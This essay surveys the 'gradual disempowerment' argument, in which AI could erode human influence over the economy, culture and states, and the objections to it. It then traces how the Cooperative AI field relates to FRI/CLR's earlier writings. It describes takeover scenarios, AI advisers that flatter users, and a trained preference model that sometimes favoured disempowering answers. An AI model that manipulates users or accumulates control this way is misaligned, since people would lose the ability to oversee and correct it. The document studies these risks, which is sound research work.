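Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Somebody in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and customers can pay because they do useful work too. If AI does the work instead, people stop earning wages, and what they want has less influence on what the economy produces. Explicit controls also weaken, because an employer can replace strikers with machines, and an industry that people refuse to work in for moral reasons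 can use AI instead.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. AI may be able to do that work too. Unlike a human worker, a trained system can be copied for the price of the computing power and isn't owed a minimum wage. Expectations speed up this change. If students think AI will soon do a certain job, fewer train for it, and employers stop teaching beginners. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

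The argument about culture borrows from evolution. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and some spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now every idea has needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can create ideas, pass them on and choose between them, that limit no longer holds.

A small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that users discovered in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so later models were trained on descriptions of Sydney. Some of those models, including one from Meta, take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it seems to have spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

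States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens. They can do without taxing them, which leads citizens to take less part in politics, and they can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. The same might happen in a state that lived on taxes from AI companies, and that state could also use AI to watch and police its citizens and fight its wars.

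The outcome could be mild or severe in each system. In the milder form people lose influence relative to machines but may live well, while in the severe form they may struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms:

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but direct a shrinking share of resources | AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
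| Culture | Human art flourishes in a niche, while AI systems make and select most of what people see | People can't understand the culture around them, and ideologies hostile to them spread without human followers |
| States | Citizens still vote, but AI systems draft, interpret and carry out the laws | Governments cut people out of decisions as a source of error and delay |

The milder outcomes would be easy to mistake for success, because GDP would rise, crime might fall and public services might improve. Kulveit and colleagues still count the loss of control as a disaster, because humanity could no longer choose how to use its resources. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, disagrees. In its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, it accepts that some versions could look like a utopia under benevolent machines. It is concerned about an accidental handover that few people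 would endorse.

### How losses spread and become permanent

These systems can keep each other in check. Governments regulate markets, for example, and public opinion influences governments. But the same connections can also weaken these checks. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both policy and attitudes to smoking. If AI companies come to control most of the economy, they will have far more money to spend on politics and the media than tobacco companies ever had.

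Using one system to repair another can also shift the burden onto the first. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. This solves the immediate problem of lost wages, but it makes citizens depend for their living on a state that no longer depends on their work. A government funded by taxes on data centres, unlike one funded by taxes on wages, doesn't lose revenue when its people become poor or emigrate. Giving the state power to protect people from manipulative AI content has a similar drawback, because it lets officials decide what citizens may hear. More direct democracy would make the state answer to its citizens, but any influence AI had on their opinions would then also affect the state.

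Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible" because people would also lose the means to correct it. Past tyrannies needed human workers and soldiers, and they tended to collapse if they couldn't meet basic human needs. People could strike, protest, desert or revolt. A state with automated police and a machine workforce could ignore a strike and break up a protest before it began. Countries that tried to limit automation would fall behind those that didn't, and people might end up with the least influence in the most powerful economies. At the extreme, humans could go extinct, since keeping people alive takes substantial resources.

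Later works fill in parts of this argument. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes infrastructure and markets so entangled with AI that removing it would risk collapse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes the loss of influence to the habit of treating human deliberation as slow and expensive. Institutions delegate more to AI to save time, and people lose the ability to do the work themselves. Eventually nobody is competent to challenge the AI's decisions, and the votes citizens still have decide little.

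*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from how likely a loss is to be permanent. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. The case is weaker on the second condition. Kulveit and colleagues describe in detail how people might lose influence, but they say much less about how likely it is that every route back would close, in every major country, before anyone used one.

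### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

If AI systems are truthful and loyal, they ought to tell people what is coming. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a LessWrong critique from August 2025, develops this into a serious objection. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people run them. These leaders have strong reasons to keep control, and their AI advisers could warn them and help them reach an agreement. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The critic can't see how these presidents and chief executives would all end up powerless.

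Jan Kulveit replied that states and large corporations don't work like that, because the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution than to its master. He asked whom a government's AI would be loyal to. If it were loyal to the state as a whole, people would end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it were loyal to the president, the country would become a personal dictatorship, which citizens and other parts of the state would resist. The critic asked why officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. No one in the thread answered either question well.

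People may also be unable to act on a warning. David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that competition can produce a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly loyal. A chief executive whose AI adviser warns that automation will eventually disempower everybody still has to keep up with competitors this year. The companies face a social dilemma like those in the first section, and good advice doesn't remove the reason to defect. It may help them negotiate an agreement, but only if each can trust the others to keep it.

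The critic also considered whether truthful advisers would be available. Companies sell what customers like, and customers may prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. The critic doubted that this pressure would suppress every warning.

### Evidence from users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some data on what users like in *Who's in Charge?*, which used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of them work at Anthropic, and the other two, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They count a person as disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't match their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't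 disempowered in this sense.

The tool looked for conversations that could have one of these effects. The most common severe risk, distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before replying, and appeared to send the messages unchanged. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

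Users gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred disempowering ones. This supports the worry that training on what people like in the moment can work against their longer-term interests. Risky conversations became more common in user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kind of user who leaves feedback may have changed.

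The study is limited evidence for the larger argument because it covers one company's product and mostly measures what a conversation might lead to, not what the user did afterwards. It also concerns individuals, while *Gradual Disempowerment* is about whole societies. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, and their human members mostly pass on what the AI suggests, important work may stop reflecting anyone's values while humans still officially do it.

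An AI's influence can grow even if the AI doesn't change. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that a system that can only give advice gains power at the rate its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose a user follows one answer in five without checking when the system is new, and four in five a year later. With advice of the same quality, the system now makes four times as many of the user's decisions. A safety test before release wouldn't detect this, because it measures how much harm a single answer can do at the start.

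### Owners and voters

Another objection is that people would keep legal control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that human wages may disappear but argues that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages of their own, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to citizens. People with money to spend would still decide which cultural products succeed.

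Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. He also thinks that nominal ownership can become empty, and gives the example of British taxes. In the Middle Ages the English king had a good deal of say over customs duties and could spend the proceeds. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects money in the king's name, but he has no real control over it. People's preferences also depend partly on what they read and watch, so whoever produces most of the culture influences what consumers want. Kulveit points out that people with almost no money already influence very rich readers through anonymous political accounts.

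A commenter objected to the example of kings, arguing that they lost power through conflict or the fear of it. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and the French Revolution gave later monarchs good reason to give up power peacefully. This is a good objection to the analogy, although *Gradual Disempowerment* also cites a more peaceful case, in which English landowners lost ground to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting out much richer.

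Even if the objection is correct, it applies only to people who own something. In an economy where 60% of income goes to labour and 40% to capital, somebody with no savings can still earn a living. If the labour share falls to zero, that person gets nothing except what owners or the state choose to give. The critic agrees, and expects extreme concentration of power among a small number of people. Both sides therefore expect most people to lose influence, but they disagree about whether the last few owners and officials would lose it too.

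Wider ownership would help, but it won't happen automatically. A commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada at the time had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Even where the law allows it, people without savings can't buy shares.

### Is this just misalignment?

The critic's broader complaint is that gradual disempowerment is not a separate risk, because its convincing versions involve either misaligned AI or a few people ending up with all the power, and researchers already study both dangers. The critic guesses, in notes described as very rough, that everybody losing control despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those.

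Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it to describe an AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with AI like that. He would agree that it couldn't happen if "aligned" meant carrying out the considered wishes of all humanity. But making AI obey its developer is much easier, and companies have a commercial reason to try.

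The critic also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. The process would take years, and in that time people could set millions of AIs to work on alignment research. If the AIs were aligned enough to help, they would soon fix the remaining problems. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the world would face an ordinary AI takeover instead. This argument is strong if alignment is a technical problem that more research can solve, but weaker if companies and governments don't want to pay for the solution.

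The critic then tried to make the strongest case for the scenario. In this version, about 20 companies develop leading AI systems and hundreds more adapt them. The systems don't seek power, but they spend part of what they earn on their own aims, which are worthless to people. Anyone who refuses to use the systems falls behind, and those who use them adopt beliefs that justify doing so. In the end, owners have to deploy AI that gives them a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99% of the value elsewhere. The critic found this more convincing than expected, but still thought cultural change on that scale unlikely.

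### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* treat technology as a force acting on a passive society. They include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. Real societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes change course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

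People also react to what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, fear of losing control to AI could cause strikes, bans or political upheaval long before AI is able to take control. Jedlička calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that competition between countries would punish those that held back. This explains why resistance might fail, but they don't try to estimate how strong it would be. The critic on LessWrong adds that a slow process leaves time to learn and respond, which is a reason to work on faster dangers first. But if influence becomes harder to recover as people lose it, waiting makes a later response less likely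 to succeed.

Jedlička's objection gives a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it isn't very reassuring, because he expects serious social conflict instead, and people could lose that conflict too.

### What labour data can show

Jobs are the easiest part of the argument to check, but job figures are hard to interpret. Suppose a country has fewer office jobs than its earlier trend would predict, because employers hired fewer people rather than laying people off. Companies might have stopped training beginners for work they planned to automate, or they might have hired too many people a few years earlier. The size of the gap also depends on whether the old trend would have continued.

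A fall in youth hiring is also weak evidence about AI unless researchers compare jobs that are more and less exposed to it. If young people had just as much trouble getting hired in less exposed jobs, something other than AI would have to explain at least part of the decline.

Even a careful comparison would not settle the larger question. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while people are still needed for the remaining tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Good wages today are therefore compatible with their argument, which makes the argument hard to refute. A weak job market could also result from a recession, or from AI that takes work away without taking control.

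Employment figures also don't show who makes the decisions. A company can let software set its strategy without cutting any staff, or replace its clerks while the board stays in charge. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital.

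## Does the cooperative AI field descend from the early writings?

FRI wrote about rivalry over AI years before anyone named a field of Cooperative AI, and CLR researchers now publish in that field. The whole field could descend from FRI's work. The two could also have developed separately and resemble each other because both groups read the same game theorists and political scientists. Or they could have started apart and merged after 2020, as people and money moved between them.

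CLR's conflict agenda clearly descends from FRI's work, though more from its later and partly unpublished work than from Tomasik's essays. For the field as a whole, separate growth and a later merger fit the documents better than descent does, though there may have been an early influence that nobody wrote down.

### From FRI to the conflict agenda

Clifton acknowledges that several sections of the agenda grew out of writings by Gloor, Oesterheld, Kokotajlo and Johannes Treutlein, who had worked on decision theory. The footnotes give the details:

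| Part of the agenda | Earlier material |
|---|---|
| AI strategy and governance | Notes by Gloor |
| Surrogate goals | Notes by Oesterheld, posts by Baumann |
| People working with or through AI systems | Notes by Gloor |
| Foundations of rational agency | Drafts by Oesterheld, Treutlein and Kokotajlo |

Several other people from FRI's circle, including Althaus, Daniel and Vollmer, commented on drafts. This is direct evidence of descent, stronger than a citation, because it shows that people from that circle supplied part of the text's content.

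Clifton's reference list contains none of Tomasik's essays, and Tomasik isn't among the 22 people Clifton thanks for comments. The list also omits Gloor's published papers and the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. It does include a 2018 book chapter by Sotala on how AI catastrophes might come about.

Tomasik and Clifton use some of the same arguments. Both draw on Fearon and Schelling, but Clifton cites them directly instead of through Tomasik, and also cites many later models of bargaining and war. Anyone who asks why rational opponents fight will probably come across Fearon, so the overlap is weak evidence that Clifton learned the argument from Tomasik.

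Unusual ideas are better evidence of descent than common ones. Surrogate goals are an unusual idea, but even they have a precursor. Clifton notes that in 1990 Werner Raub discussed changing one's preferences to get better results for everybody, and applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Another is cooperation between agents who can't affect each other, the subject of Oesterheld's long 2017 paper. The agenda explains it with a game by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to reply "C" or "D" without talking to the others. A "C" gives every other player $2, and a "D" gives the sender $5. If all twenty send "C", each gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if all send "D", each gets $5.

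A player gets $5 more by sending "D" than by sending "C", whatever the others do. But the players know that they were all chosen for being highly rational, so one player's decision is evidence of what the others will decide. On this reasoning, a player should send "C". Oesterheld extended the argument to agents in distant parts of the universe. It is hard to see how this subject would have entered an agenda on AI conflict except through FRI.

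### The dates and the acknowledgements

Dafoe and colleagues date the first draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* to August 2019, five months before CLR published Clifton's agenda. They circulated a statement of the field's aims to possible workshop organisers in June 2020 and published it that September. The finished paper is dated 15 December 2020.

The published agenda therefore can't have prompted the first draft, but Clifton was already working on the agenda by then. The access dates for web pages in its references run from February to November 2019. Two groups were preparing long documents about cooperation and AI at the same time, and either could have heard about the other's plans. Baumann's posts on surrogate goals had also been public for more than a year.

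The acknowledgements give little sign of such contact. Dafoe and colleagues name 25 people who gave input or took part in discussions, and none of them wrote the FRI texts or notes behind Clifton's agenda. Only one of the 25, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, is also among the 22 people who commented on Clifton's drafts. Shah could have told each group about the other, but the acknowledgements don't show that he did.

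There were also less direct connections. János Kramár, who commented on Clifton's drafts, wrote a 2020 paper on the board game Diplomacy with a team that included Yoram Bachrach and Thore Graepel, who both co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Michael Dennis, who also commented on Clifton's drafts, wrote a paper with Shah for the 2020 workshop on Cooperative AI. By 2020, people in the two circles knew each other or had colleagues in common. This makes it more likely that the groups were aware of each other, but it doesn't show who influenced whom.

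### What the citations show

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites several hundred works, none of them by Tomasik, Gloor, Sotala, Baumann, Oesterheld, Treutlein, Kokotajlo or Clifton.

Dafoe and colleagues at DeepMind and Oxford cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2020 report by Critch and Krueger, and a 2014 paper by Yudkowsky, Christiano and others on programs that cooperate after proving things about each other's code. Because they knew and used some of the literature closest to FRI's, the absence of FRI's own work is a little more significant than it would be if they had simply overlooked writing from small AI safety groups.

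It is still weak evidence, because the list also omits the authors' own work on closely related subjects. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda on AI governance is missing, and so is a 2018 paper on cooperation between learning agents that Graepel wrote with Baumann. The authors could therefore also have left out other people's work that they knew.

The two reference lists also have a good deal in common. At least two dozen works appear in both, among them:

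- Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, and papers by Fearon and Powell on why wars happen
- a study of how medieval merchant guilds made rulers' promises to traders believable
- Tennenholtz's paper on program equilibrium, and later work by Critch on agents that can read each other's code
- the experiments by Leibo and colleagues with agents that gather apples and hunt in packs
- a method called "learning with opponent-learning awareness", in which an agent considers how its behaviour will change what its opponent learns

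Both groups could have found these works on their own. Fearon and Powell are standard reading for a political scientist such as Dafoe, and Leibo and Graepel wrote the paper on apples and wolves themselves. Fearon also spoke at the 2020 workshop on Cooperative AI, so researchers in the field did not need FRI to learn his ideas.

The field also has older precursors in computer science. Dafoe and colleagues trace research on interacting agents back to the 1970s. They credit Sarit Kraus with arguing in 1997 that researchers should study agents whose interests partly conflict, as well as agents that share a goal. They also cite *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*, a November 2019 paper that Bertino and others wrote for an American computing association. Several groups evidently took up the subject at about the same time.

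If the field had descended from FRI, one might expect its founding paper to cite FRI's more distinctive work, on surrogate goals, commitment races or cooperation across the universe. It cites none of the texts in which these ideas appeared. It does cite the book in which Hofstadter reprinted his columns on cooperation, but Hofstadter was famous long before FRI existed.

### Influence on CLR

Other researchers clearly had some influence on CLR. Clifton cites a series of papers by DeepMind researchers and suggests using the video games of Leibo and colleagues to study how AI systems might fail to cooperate. Clifton also says that the agenda's questions about strategy overlap with those in Dafoe's 2018 agenda.

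In that earlier document, *AI Governance* (2018), Dafoe asks what institutions would help humanity through the arrival of advanced AI. In one scenario, a leading laboratory expects to reach superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in areas that might include cyber-operations, persuasion and bargaining. Dafoe asks what agreements and organisations would keep companies and countries from racing for a short-term advantage.

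The document lists four sources of catastrophe:

- totalitarian rule that AI makes very hard to overthrow
- war between great powers
- superhuman AI that isn't fully aligned with human values, a danger that racing increases
- competition that repeatedly forces people to give up what they value in order to keep up

The first three resemble Tomasik's 2013 worries about totalitarian use, AI as a weapon and careless racing. But Dafoe supports the point about racing with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which Tomasik also used. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published that model, and Dafoe later worked there. The common source explains the resemblance without any contact between Dafoe and Tomasik.

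Dafoe and FRI also wrote partly for the same readers. Dafoe addresses his agenda to people who prioritise extreme risks, including many in the effective altruism movement, to which FRI's parent organisation belonged. Dafoe and Clifton both thank Shulman and the governance researcher Matthijs Maas in their agendas. In a community this small, ideas pass easily in conversation, and a reader may later forget where an idea came from.

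Dafoe's agenda probably also shaped the 2020 paper, though that paper doesn't cite it. In 2018 Dafoe wrote that good institutions are close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* then listed institutions as one of its four capabilities and asked AI researchers to help build them, whereas Dafoe's agenda had mostly addressed students of politics and policy.

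### Baumann's experiment with DeepMind

The clearest link before 2020 is *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), a paper that Baumann wrote at University College London with Graepel of DeepMind and the computer scientist John Shawe-Taylor. They asked whether an outside AI, which they called a "planning agent", could teach two others to cooperate by handing out rewards and punishments. Economists use the term "mechanism design" for changing the rules of a game to get a better outcome, as police and courts do when they make crime less attractive.

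With no limit on payments, the planner can solve the problem simply by paying each player whatever the other earns. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. With the extra payments, each player gets 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

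In the experiment, the planner had to learn what to pay, and its rewards and punishments were capped at 3. An ordinary learning method works badly here because the planner wants to raise the players' total earnings from the original game, and its payments don't count towards that total. They help only by changing what the players learn to do next. So the planner looks one step ahead. If θ stands for the players' current strategies, Δθ for the changes they are about to make, and V for their total earnings, it adjusts its payments to increase

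V(θ + Δθ)

where Δθ depends on the payments.

Each player began by cooperating a quarter of the time. They played 4,000 rounds with the planner, and then another 4,000 after the researchers had switched it off. These are the chances that both players cooperated, averaged over ten runs:

| Game | Never had a planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
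| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, so the planner was no longer needed once the players had learned to cooperate. In the other two games it is not an equilibrium, and cooperation needs continued supervision. The result for Chicken varied widely between runs.

The planner spent less on supervision over time. Suppose it can either give 2 points for cooperating or take away 2 for defecting, and that it spends 2 points either way. When players cooperate 25% of the time, rewards use an average of 0.5 points per move and punishments use 1.5. When they cooperate 99% of the time, rewards use 1.98 and punishments only 0.02. The planner learned to start with rewards and switch to punishments, which it then rarely had to use.

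The planner did less well under more realistic conditions. When it had to estimate the effects of its rewards from the results of play, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3%, and it handed out over four times as many points per round. When it could only move points from one player to the other, cooperation in the Stag Hunt fell to 69.2% and varied greatly between runs. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the planner needs to make joint defection less attractive in that game, which it can't do by moving points from one defector to the other.

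The planner can also see every move, reward or punish both sides, and count on them to respond. No one has these powers over rival states. The experiment is a tiny model of the stronger international institutions that Tomasik hoped for. But economists had studied mechanism design since the 1960s, so this resemblance doesn't show that the experiment came from his essays.

Baumann chose the topic because of FRI's concerns. He wanted to reduce s-risks, and thought better mechanism design would make conflicts between future AI systems less likely to escalate. The paper doesn't explain this motivation. It cites no FRI work and mentions only "disastrous outcomes" and security risks. A reader who relied on its references would miss the connection, which is the best reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from the missing citations in the 2020 paper.

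However, the collaboration doesn't show that DeepMind got the subject from FRI. Graepel had already published on social dilemmas with Leibo and others in 2017, and Baumann and colleagues cite that work. Baumann seems to have found a research group already studying the problem he cared about. He may have influenced Graepel's later thinking about it, but nothing in the 2020 paper has to be explained that way.

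### Merger after 2020

By 2022 Baumann was using the new field's language. In his thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, which Graepel and Shawe-Taylor supervised, Baumann (2022) presents his research as part of a new subfield. He sorts problems of cooperation along the same lines as Dafoe and colleagues, for example by how far the agents' interests conflict and by whether researchers take the view of one agent or of a social planner.

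Baumann also raises CLR's concerns about incompatible commitments and different ideas of fairness. He points out that most experiments on social dilemmas avoid the problem of fairness because they have one obvious cooperative outcome. He adds that some agents may be malicious and not want to use a peaceful method, however good it is.

He suggests aiming for partial cooperation when full cooperation fails. In one proposal, an agent multiplies the other agent's gains by a number α between 0 and 1 and adds the result to its own gains. At α = 0 it is selfish, and at α = 1 it cares equally about both. An agent with α = 0.5 will give up 1 point whenever the other gains more than 2. The agent estimates how much weight the other gives to its interests, then sets α to match or slightly exceed that estimate.

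This gradual form of tit-for-tat could keep a small disagreement from ending all cooperation. But an agent may mistake a clumsy partner for a hostile one. Baumann leaves tests of the proposal to future research. The proposal's aim of avoiding the worst outcomes fits FRI's priorities, while its method belongs to the kind of research Graepel's group was doing.

Oesterheld, who had been at FRI, also moved into the field and wrote *Foundations of Cooperative AI* with Conitzer. The paper proposes research on how game theory changes when the players are advanced AI systems. Clifton and Oesterheld co-wrote the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks with, among others, Edward Hughes and Leibo, who had co-written the 2020 paper, and Kulveit, who argued that gradual disempowerment is a risk. The foundation has also featured work on safe Pareto improvements, which grew out of surrogate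 goals. So at least one of FRI's distinctive ideas reached the field, though after the field had its name.

Funding may have helped the early writings influence the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, later called Polaris Ventures, and Dafoe became one of its trustees. The foundation gave early support to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that Conitzer directs and where Oesterheld has worked.

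If the funder had close ties to the Effective Altruism Foundation, FRI's concerns could have affected which parts of the field grew. That would be a real influence, but it wouldn't mean FRI supplied the field's original ideas, since a donor can support researchers because they already work on something the donor cares about. The money also came after the 2020 paper, so it could have contributed to the merger but could not have shaped the paper's contents.

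### Evidence that would settle the matter

Citations can miss what authors heard in conversation, read and forgot, or left out because a blog post seemed out of place in an academic paper. A citation doesn't prove much influence either, since authors often add references after working out their argument. The reference list in the web version of Clifton's agenda includes works from 2021, so it isn't an exact record of what Clifton had read by January 2020.

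Other records would be more informative:

- **The August 2019 draft.** If it already contains the four capabilities and the discussion of coercion, Clifton's published agenda can't be their source. If the discussion of threats first appears in a draft from 2020, CLR's influence becomes more plausible.
- **Comments and invitations.** Clifton thanks the participants of CLR's research retreat and workshops without naming them. Attendance lists would show whether any of the 2020 authors were there. The list of people who received the workshop statement in June 2020 would show whether they consulted anyone from CLR.
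- **Correspondence between Baumann and Graepel.** Messages from 2017 and 2018 might show whether Baumann discussed s-risks or surrogate goals with Graepel, or only the experiment.
- **Grant and board records.** These would show who at the Center for Emerging Risk Research proposed the $15 million commitment, what they hoped it would achieve, and whether they had worked for the Effective Altruism Foundation.
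- **Interviews.** The authors could say when they first heard of FRI and what they took from it. Their memories would be most useful if dated messages or drafts supported them, because people who have since become colleagues may easily misremember how early they began to influence each other.

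## What the early writings foresaw about competition and what they left out

The founders of cooperative AI may never have read FRI's work, but FRI's members could still have seen the same dangers first. How much they foresaw depends on what counts. Somebody who mentions a danger in half a sentence has done less than somebody who explains how it would come about, and an explanation alone gives other researchers little to work with. A concern can therefore have got to one of three stages:

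- named, if an author mentions it and moves on
- given a mechanism, if an author explains how one step leads to the next
- turned into research, if somebody builds a model of it or works out a remedy that others can test

Tomasik wrote most of what FRI published on competition. His fullest treatment is the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), a very long essay that he revised until January 2019. By the end of that year, FRI's authors had taken nine concerns this far:

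| Concern | Stage | What FRI's authors wrote | New with FRI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races between states | Mechanism | A threatened state treats AI as a weapon and hurries | No, Shulman and others had described it |
| Neglect of safety | Mechanism | Racing teams skimp on precautions | No, it comes from the model by Armstrong and colleagues |
| Secrecy between teams | Mechanism | Secrecy hampers work on safety but also slows the race | Partly, as a reply to Bostrom |
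| Many private developers | Named | A dozen companies might be unable to coordinate | Hardly |
| Threats | Research | Surrogate goals, and a model of what only the threatener knows | Mostly |
| Verification | Mechanism | A state that can't check on its rival suspects it of arming | No, it was a familiar problem of nuclear arms control |
| Economic competition | Mechanism | Machines outproduce people and then gain political power | Partly |
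| Selection for competitive values | Mechanism | Competition removes whatever doesn't help anyone compete | Little, Bostrom had described it |
| Institutions' dependence on human labour | Not reached | An aside about kings and their servants | No |

Only threats became research. The economic concerns got a few vivid paragraphs, and nobody at FRI built on them.

### Competition in markets

Tomasik's 2013 essay on arms races briefly discusses markets. He observes that competition prevails over cooperation in most of them, partly because of antitrust law. Companies lose by competing, but their customers gain. Countries that hurry to build a "quick, hacky AI" lose too, but the only ones who might gain are the unsafe AIs. He adds that anyone who cares about those AIs for their own sake should count the loss as smaller, but that there would still be more to share if everyone slowed down. Tomasik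 uses markets only as an analogy to explain what countries do, and he doesn't ask what happens to people when companies compete by using AI.

He also feared a "Wild West race" among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to coordinate or compromise. He thought a race between governments could easily be better, and that governments that understood the danger might be able to halt private development. He gave no further argument, but the model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. If nobody knows anyone's capability and µ = 1, two very hostile states (e = 1) run a 50% risk of disaster, while twelve equally hostile companies run a 92% risk. Companies probably hate each other less than enemy states do, but the twelve companies' enmity would have to fall to one sixth of that level (e = 1/6) to bring their risk down to 50%.

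The 2014 essay goes much further. Tomasik expects a "soft takeoff", in which AI improves gradually and many parts of society change together. Machines might first become valuable trading partners, then put people out of business by being more productive. They would then gain political influence and soon control the world. He compares this to one species or web browser displacing another. He also calls the world economy a kind of paperclip maximiser, an idea he credits to a friend, because it keeps improving itself and moves in directions that nobody chose. Critch's story of a "production web" of automated companies, published seven years later, is very similar.

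Tomasik sketched a scenario in which people lose control to machines that are on their side. Software assistants learn to predict what their owners want. By 2065 they do most tasks as well as a human assistant, and by 2095 some people have dozens of them. When assistants make disastrous mistakes, courts hold the owners responsible. People become more cautious, but strong competitive pressure keeps them automating. By 2110 the world moves too fast for biological humans to take part. The assistants run most of it, and they mostly protect their owners because they learned their goals from those owners. Tomasik offered this as one of hundreds of possible versions, and he didn't know whether the assistants' goals would later drift.

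The story doesn't explain why people had influence to begin with. Kulveit and colleagues later traced that influence to the need for human work, but neither Tomasik's other essays nor FRI's papers do so. Tomasik expected automation to create jobs over the following 30 years, because people would have to build, maintain and repair the systems and produce data to train them.

In a remark about rulers, Tomasik came closest to asking how a ruler would treat people it no longer needed. He argued that a computer, unlike a human king, can reprogram its servants to want to obey, so once it has power it is unlikely to lose it to a rebellion from within. The same reasoning would explain why citizens could no longer resist a government with automated police. But Tomasik used the point to argue that a single power will probably rule in the end, and did not go on to ask how it would treat those people.

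After another story, in which military AIs take over through a war between China and the United States, he conceded that he had ignored the "significant and possibly dominating implications of economically driven AI".

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016, last edited in August 2019), Althaus and Gloor mention "an AI-based economy decoupled from human interests" but don't explain how an economy would become decoupled. They list it beside superintelligent AI as something that might fill space with factories and worker robots, some of which could suffer. Their last sentence refers to a general trend for things to go wrong "when actors only follow their own incentives", which is a fair short description of structural risk.

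### Eroded values and lost leverage

FRI's writings discuss another effect of competition at greater length: it might gradually remove everything people value. Sotala and Gloor start from a scenario of Bostrom's in which most minds are uploads, computer copies of human brains, that work constantly. Nobody knows whether happy minds would be the most productive. If anxious or miserable ones got more done, competition would fill the world with them.

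Sotala and Gloor add two reasons for pessimism. A society needs many things to go right at once to go well, so changes that nobody steers will mostly be for the worse. Bad events also tend to affect people more strongly and for longer than good ones. As some evidence against pessimism, they report that people in slums are more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect. But a person can be satisfied with life and still suffer, so Sotala and Gloor leave the question open.

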